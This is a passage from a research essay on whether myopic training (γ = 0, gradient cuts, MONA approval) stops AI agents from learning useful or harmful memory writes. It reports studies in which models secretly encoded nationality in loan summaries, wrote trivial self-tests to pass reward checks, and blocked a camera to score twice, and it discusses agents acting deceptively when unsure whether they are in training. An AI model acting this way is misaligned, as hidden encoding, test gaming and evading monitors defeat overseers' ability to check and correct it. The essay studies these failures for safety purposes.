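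The difference grew with model size in tests on Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This result is harder to interpret because the models had already undergone ordinary training. Further training with the gradient cut might have preserved some pre-caching or hurt the larger models for other reasons. All the training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

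Arithmetic depends on preparation far more than ordinary prose does. When GPT-2 learned to multiply four-digit numbers by eight-digit ones, it got 99% right with ordinary training and 26% with the gradient cut. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict, so the model can use those positions for other computation. On products of two five-digit numbers, longer padding reduced accuracy from 39% to 5% for the model trained with the gradient cut, while an ordinary model with the same padding got 99% right. The ordinary model apparently used the extra positions for calculation. Training did not reward the other model for this, and it had to find the relevant digits in a longer sequence.

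Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in very small models trained on children's stories. Cutting the gradient raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a difference of 0.76 compared with 0.12 for GPT-2. The two studies used different models and texts, and they also cut the gradient in different places. Attention uses trained weights to convert an old hidden state into a form that later positions can search and read. Wu's group counted this conversion as part of the later position, so later losses still trained those weights. Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after the conversion, so later losses could not train the conversion of earlier states. "Cutting the gradient between steps" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which step the conversion belongs to. This difference may explain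 part of the gap between the two results.

Models could not learn some tasks without the gradient from later losses. In one task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the letter A in the first half. The model has to mark each token that follows an A, but the mark doesn't help predict the random tokens, so only later losses can train it. No model learned this task with that gradient cut. The small story models, however, represented parts of speech about as well with the cut as without it.

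*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the task matters. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the internal computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens, but in path-finding tasks the information was about tokens much further ahead. This information could come from pre-caching or breadcrumbs. In Gemma 2, a larger pretrained model, Rofin and colleagues found evidence for breadcrumbs. The features that most affected later predictions, relative to the next one, were less useful for forecasting tokens up to five positions ahead. However, the researchers could examine only the finished model, not how its features developed.

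A different approach is to give storage its own place in the network. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction there and soon discards the hidden states it used, while those at the original token remain available to all later positions. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so the separation accounts for 0.020 of the improvement. Its contribution was similar at all five model sizes, although most of the results come from a single training run each. Storing and predicting seem to compete for the same hidden states, but only mildly.

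Hidden states can also help when a model feeds them back into itself for another pass. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports that a billion-parameter model still benefited from such a pass when no gradient flowed through the fed-back states, but much less than when it did. As in the bit task, memory can be useful without being trained for later use, but that training makes it more useful.

### Whether the agent is the whole system or a single step

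Someone might object that the sampled-write cases describe the wrong agent. A policy and its memory work as one system, and moving the boundary between them need not change how that system behaves. If only the whole system counts as the agent, then writing down the bit is part of computing its answer rather than a separate action, and a myopic objective should train it like any other part of the computation.

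The objection has merit when applied to behaviour, because a policy that looks harmless at each step may use its notes to carry out a long plan. Anyone assessing what a system might do should therefore examine the policy and its notes together. But calling the composite the agent does not tell us which way training will push, because the two hidden-state cases have the same composite agent, rewards and γ, and training pushes them in opposite directions.

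It also doesn't remove the trade that safety researchers wanted to prevent. With the gradient intact, the composite gives up 0.01 at step 1 to earn 1 at step 2. A defender could reply that only outward actions count as decisions, and that storage is a running cost, like electricity. That definition is consistent, but an agent could satisfy it while preparing for the future as much as its memory allows, so it gives much less protection than one-step myopia seemed to.

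The opposite view treats each step as a separate agent, with memory as a message from one to the next. In one of the definitions in Wu and colleagues, the parameters for step 1 minimise the loss at step 1 alone, and those for step 2 minimise the loss at step 2, taking the first set as given. In the bit task, the first agent avoids the penalty of 0.01 and the second has to guess. All four cases are clear under this view, because any signal from step 2 to step 1 violates myopia.

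Its main difficulty is that real networks use the same weights at every step. Improving the weights for step 2 also changes the computation at step 1, even if no gradient passes through the memory. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing and measured it in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented even squares that had no effect on the legal next moves. On their scale, circuit sharing contributed 2.9 to 9.9 (95% confidence interval) to these representations, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. But shared weights don't always produce useful messages. The loan model used the same weights for both steps but did not encode nationality under one-step training.

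It is also unclear how long each separate agent should last. A step could be a single token or a whole response, but a memory command in AtomMem spans many tokens. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, and advise making each step as large as overseers can evaluate accurately. If a designer merged the two steps of the bit task into one, γ = 0 would no longer separate the write from its reward.

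Separate agents might also cooperate. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that agents at different steps reason alike and may know it. Each could conclude that if it refuses to press the button, its predecessor probably refused too, which leaves it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. The same reasoning applies to notes. Suppose the agent at each step in a long chain can gain 1 by reading a note from the previous agent and loses 0.01 if it writes one for the next. If all of them write, each gains 0.99, even though none cares about later reward.

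One-step policy-gradient training discourages this cooperation, because a write carries a penalty of 0.01 whether or not the previous step wrote anything. A commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient methods discourage it in general, but that selecting between whole policies might favour it.

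## How training can reward memory writes despite a myopic objective

Setting γ to 0 and cutting the gradient between steps stop a later reward from directly training an earlier write. The later reward can still favour the write indirectly if developers choose between whole agents, or if a learner fails to separate the effects of its previous and current actions. Developers who want to keep some writes can reward them when the agent makes them.

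### Choosing between trained agents

In the bit task, writing a 1 costs 0.01 and lets the agent name the bit correctly one step later. Suppose an agent answers with whatever its memory contains, and writes with probability p after seeing a 1. Its total reward over the two steps averages

0.5 + 0.495p

With γ = 0 and a sampled write, training pushes p towards 0. Suppose a developer trains several agents this way and stops before p reaches 0. An agent with p = 0.3 averages a total reward of 0.65, and one with p = 0.1 averages 0.55. If the developer keeps the agent with the highest total reward, this selects for writing, even though training never gave any write credit for the answer.

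Selection on total reward can also exert much stronger pressure than training on immediate reward. Raising p by 0.1 lowers the average immediate reward at step 1 by 0.0005 but raises the total by 0.0495, about a hundred times as much. Researchers apply this kind of selection whenever they choose between random seeds, learning rates or saved versions of a model by their scores over whole episodes. A single choice can only pick out a memory-writing habit that arose by chance, but repeated rounds of copying and further training can make such a habit common.

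### The 2020 experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect on very small learners. They were interested in algorithms that change the data they later receive, as a news recommender does when it changes what its readers like. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve performance but the learner does not learn it.

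Their main task is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past, choosing at each step to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The environment also subtracts 0.5 at every step, whichever action the agent chooses. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, but defecting always gives the higher immediate reward. The environment's hidden state is the agent's last action, so each action writes one bit that the agent never sees and that directly affects its next reward.

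Each agent has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and learns by REINFORCE with γ = 0. Agents trained in this way almost always learned to defect, as a myopic objective intends. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and repeats two operations after every T steps:

1. It replaces the worst-scoring 20% of the agents with copies of agents from the best-scoring 20%.
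2. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and a shorter interval creates more opportunities to copy it. The researchers saw the same pattern in a prediction task, where a deliberately poor guess about one number made another number easier to predict at the next step.

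These experiments, however, scored each agent only by its reward on the last step of the interval, not by its total reward. Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the score was a single immediate reward. This can happen because that reward includes the benefit of the agent's previous action. An agent that usually cooperates probably did so on the previous step, so its current reward probably includes the extra 1.

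Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 at first, and the algorithm replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the new defector earns 0.5, but the original one earns −0.5. One step later, both earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the algorithm begins to replace the defectors with cooperators. Defection doesn't spread because each agent benefits from it for only one step.

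A control experiment comes closer to selection by total reward. It replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the agents to increase their summed reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. The two experiments suggest that selection can produce non-myopic behavior despite a myopic objective, either by scoring several steps at once or by scoring one step whose reward depends on the agent's earlier actions.

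### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5 reward, but the benefit now goes to whichever competing learner arrives in that copy next.

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another.

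It did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user makes that type more interested in similar articles, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. The recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders in each trial and selected for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster.

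Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with selection changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think swapping suits this problem badly because the copies become different over time, so a good recommendation in one may be a poor one in another. They built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it shows how selection can increase this effect but doesn't measure how large the effect is on real services.

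### Rewards from a bit the learner cannot see

A myopic learner can also come to favour a write without any selection between agents. Suppose, as in the prisoner's dilemma but without the constant −0.5, that an action reduces the immediate reward by 0.5 and sets a bit that adds 1 to the reward at the next step. Not taking the action leaves the immediate reward unchanged and clears the bit. The learner estimates the immediate reward of each choice by averaging the rewards it has received for that choice. If it can't see the bit, each average depends on how often the bit happened to be set when it made that choice.

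Suppose the learner repeats its last choice 90% of the time and makes each choice equally often overall. When it takes the action, the bit is already set 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. When it does not take the action, the bit is set 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1.

| What the learner knows | Take the action | Don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| The bit is set | 0.5 | 1 |
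| The bit is not set | −0.5 | 0 |
| Nothing about the bit | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A learner that sees the bit finds that the action loses 0.5 whatever the bit's value, and correctly rejects it at γ = 0. If the learner can't see the bit, it can come to prefer the action, because it credits its present choice with a reward that its previous choice produced. This happens only if it repeats its previous choice more than 75% of the time.

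Making the bit visible removes this confusion, but it would not stop selection between agents, since an agent that always takes the action still earns more. The formal construction of external memory gives the same protection, because the policy observes its memory. In a language-model agent, however, stored entries that a search fails to return could still act like the unseen bit.

Krueger and colleagues found a related failure in Q-learning with γ = 0. Their learner estimated the value of each action as the average of all immediate rewards that had followed it, and chose an action at random 10% of the time. It cooperated in most steps in 10 of 30 runs, and much longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. With context swapping, the learner never cooperated in most steps.

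The example above shows the right mechanism but exaggerates the difference in value. In the failed runs, the values of cooperating and defecting were almost equal, both near −0.07, or 0.43 without the constant −0.5. Random exploration alone would not correlate consecutive actions. If cooperating were always the preferred action, the learner would cooperate 95% of the time. The bit would then be set 95% of the time whichever action came next, so defecting would look better by 0.5.

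The link appears when the learner occasionally changes its preference but averages over its whole history. If it spends half its time preferring each action, in long stretches, the averages are 0.405 for cooperating and 0.095 for defecting, almost exactly as in the example. The learner then cooperates more, so the bit is usually set when it does defect, and the average for defecting rises until it matches the average for cooperating. A rough calculation puts this balance at about 89% cooperation, with both values near −0.05 on the paper's scale. These figures are close to the values the paper reports and to the 80–90% cooperation in the failed runs it shows in detail.

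The failure also depended on a particular kind of start, in which the environment was set to "cooperate" and the learner had one invented memory of defecting and receiving −0.5. Without a start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour when part of the state is hidden, but it gives little reason to expect the problem to be common.

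### Approving a write when the agent makes it

So far the later reward has favoured a write by accident. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, allows for useful preparation on purpose. At each step the agent maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In the bit task, an overseer who values a correct note at 0.3 gives a credit of −0.01 + 0.3 = 0.29 for writing a 1 after seeing a 1. The agent learns to write it, even though γ is 0 and the later answer contributes nothing to the credit.

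The overseer has to understand what makes a note useful. If it gives a reward of 0.3 for any write, whatever the agent has seen, the agent learns to write a 1 every time. Its memory then contains no information about what it saw, and half its answers are wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy. If the approval instead equals the expected future reward when a particular expert takes over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The second guarantee is weak for memory, because an expert who ignores the memory would do equally well whatever it contained. The approval for a write would then be zero, and the agent would never learn to use the memory.

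The experiments tested MONA in three settings, two of which pass text from one step to the next. In one of those two, the loan task, ordinary training taught the model to secretly encode nationality in its rewritten text, and MONA did not.

In the other text task, a model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For one sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less reward from its own tests but did better on separate, more thorough ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

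The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can get twice the reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera, which leaves a trace in the world that helps it later. MONA agents did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over more steps did. Agents that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so under MONA, so the method can remove this behaviour as well as prevent agents from learning it.

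These results are better evidence that MONA discourages harmful writes than that approval can teach useful ones. In the loan task, the overseer's signal depended only on whether the text mentioned nationality, not on whether the text would help with the decision. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed this signal, rewarding mentions of nationality, and got similar results. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. In Camera Dropbox, approval helped agents learn the task, but they could see the whole grid and did not need to remember anything.

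### Where approval goes wrong

Approval loses its protective effect if it depends on the results of the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and rewarding the summary according to the copy's decision. This brought the later reward back into the score for the write. The trained model again encoded nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

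A related test shows how the hidden message developed under ordinary training. Early on, a frozen model could use the summaries nearly as well as the trained one, so the writer was mostly exploiting how an untrained reader reacts to a gloomy description. Later, the trained model used them increasingly better than the frozen one. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as the two steps learning to coordinate, with the second getting better at decoding what the first wrote.

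*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the exact approval signal with a learned one. One classifier estimates the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it leads to blocking the camera. The approval is the difference between these two probabilities.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
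|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data released by Farquhar's group, so they confirm the published figures but do not independently repeat the training. The last column comes from a short pilot in which Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. An agent that rarely pushes in one box has had little chance to learn the longer trick with two, so the absence of hacking in this column is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

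Approval can also fail within a single step. MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer's current opinion, which it can do by writing notes that look useful. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo about an AI that writes a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, while one who doesn't is worse at predicting its effects. An overseer of memory writes faces the same choice, since it has to read a note to judge its value.

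### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

The argument so far concerns what training rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, distinguishes this from how the resulting agent reasons. Training scores only what an agent does, and agents with different goals can do the same things. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing the resulting behaviour, and that a model could pursue a long-term plan because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

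Xu and Hubinger add that an agent could care only about the present and still act as if it were planning ahead, one reason being that it may not know what the current time step is. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 now but lowers the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that assigns probability q to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains if q is above 0.1. Similarly, a system unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for a benefit it could be about to receive.

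Another reason is that myopia doesn't limit what the goal can be. An agent might have the immediate goal of never pressing the button. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that the more contrived goals would arise in practice, because those goals seem more complicated than the ones training is meant to teach.

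They suggest looking for a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an agent would never cooperate with copies of itself or wonder which step it is at. One commenter replies that this would require such precise control over an AI's beliefs that it would probably be about as hard as giving the AI the right goals. A more optimistic commenter expects policy-gradient training to discourage cooperation unless developers also select between whole policies. The 2020 results support this view, since REINFORCE alone taught agents to defect and adding selection often taught them to cooperate. That commenter still worries about agents that are unsure where they are, and about long-term values prevailing when a system reasons at length.

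Another reply cites the 2020 experiments to argue that rewarding myopic behaviour is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will need to examine how a system reaches its decisions. That would first require a clearer account of what myopic reasoning is. The experiments can't settle the matter, because an agent with one parameter does not reason about its situation. They show that a training process can be less myopic than its designers intended, which is a different problem from a system looking further ahead than its training process optimised for.

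### Resetting, swapping and cutting

Designers can limit unintended rewards for memory writes by resetting the memory, moving learners between runs, or cutting gradients. Each method acts on a different path from a write to a later reward.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What can still favour a write | What useful memory it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the memory after each episode | benefits that reach later episodes through the memory | rewards later in the same episode; traces elsewhere in the world | everything saved in earlier episodes |
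| Move learners between runs | most of the advantage from helping one's own later steps | benefits shared by similar learners; approval | private codes and habits suited to one run |
| Cut gradients between steps | training of hidden states by later losses | selection between agents; averages over an unseen bit; approval | computation that pays off only later |

Resetting the store is the simplest remedy and gives the firmest guarantee that nothing in the store survives. It would also remove the benefit of a lasting store like MemCon's, which became more useful over 400 tasks. Resetting does not affect memory kept elsewhere, so clearing a recommender's notes does not restore its users' former interests. Resetting between steps within an episode would block every use of the memory, and would reduce accuracy in the bit task to 50%.

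Swapping keeps the information but gives its benefit to another learner. In the bit task, an agent that always writes after seeing a 1 would lose an average of 0.005 per episode without gaining anything, so selection would now favour agents that don't write. If the learner moves and the memory stays with its run, the note still describes the right bit, and the new learner can use it if both follow the same code. If half the learners use the opposite code, a randomly chosen reader is right only half the time. This should be less of a problem with an Ok buffer, because a saved observation means the same thing to every learner. If the memory moves without its run, the note describes some other run's bit and is useless under any code.

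Cutting gradients leaves the memory's contents in place, and how much it hurts performance depends on the task. It raised GPT-2's loss on ordinary text only slightly but greatly reduced its accuracy at multiplication. It would have changed nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the benefit of cooperating passed through the environment, so there was no gradient to cut.

Unlike all three, approval rewards a write at the step where the agent makes it. A designer could therefore swap learners to remove unintended rewards, and use approval to bring back the writes that an overseer considers useful. Neither Krueger's group nor Farquhar's tested this combination. Selecting agents by their immediate reward would not replace the swap, since cooperation emerged even at T = 1. The score also has to come from a situation that the agent's own earlier writes did not create.
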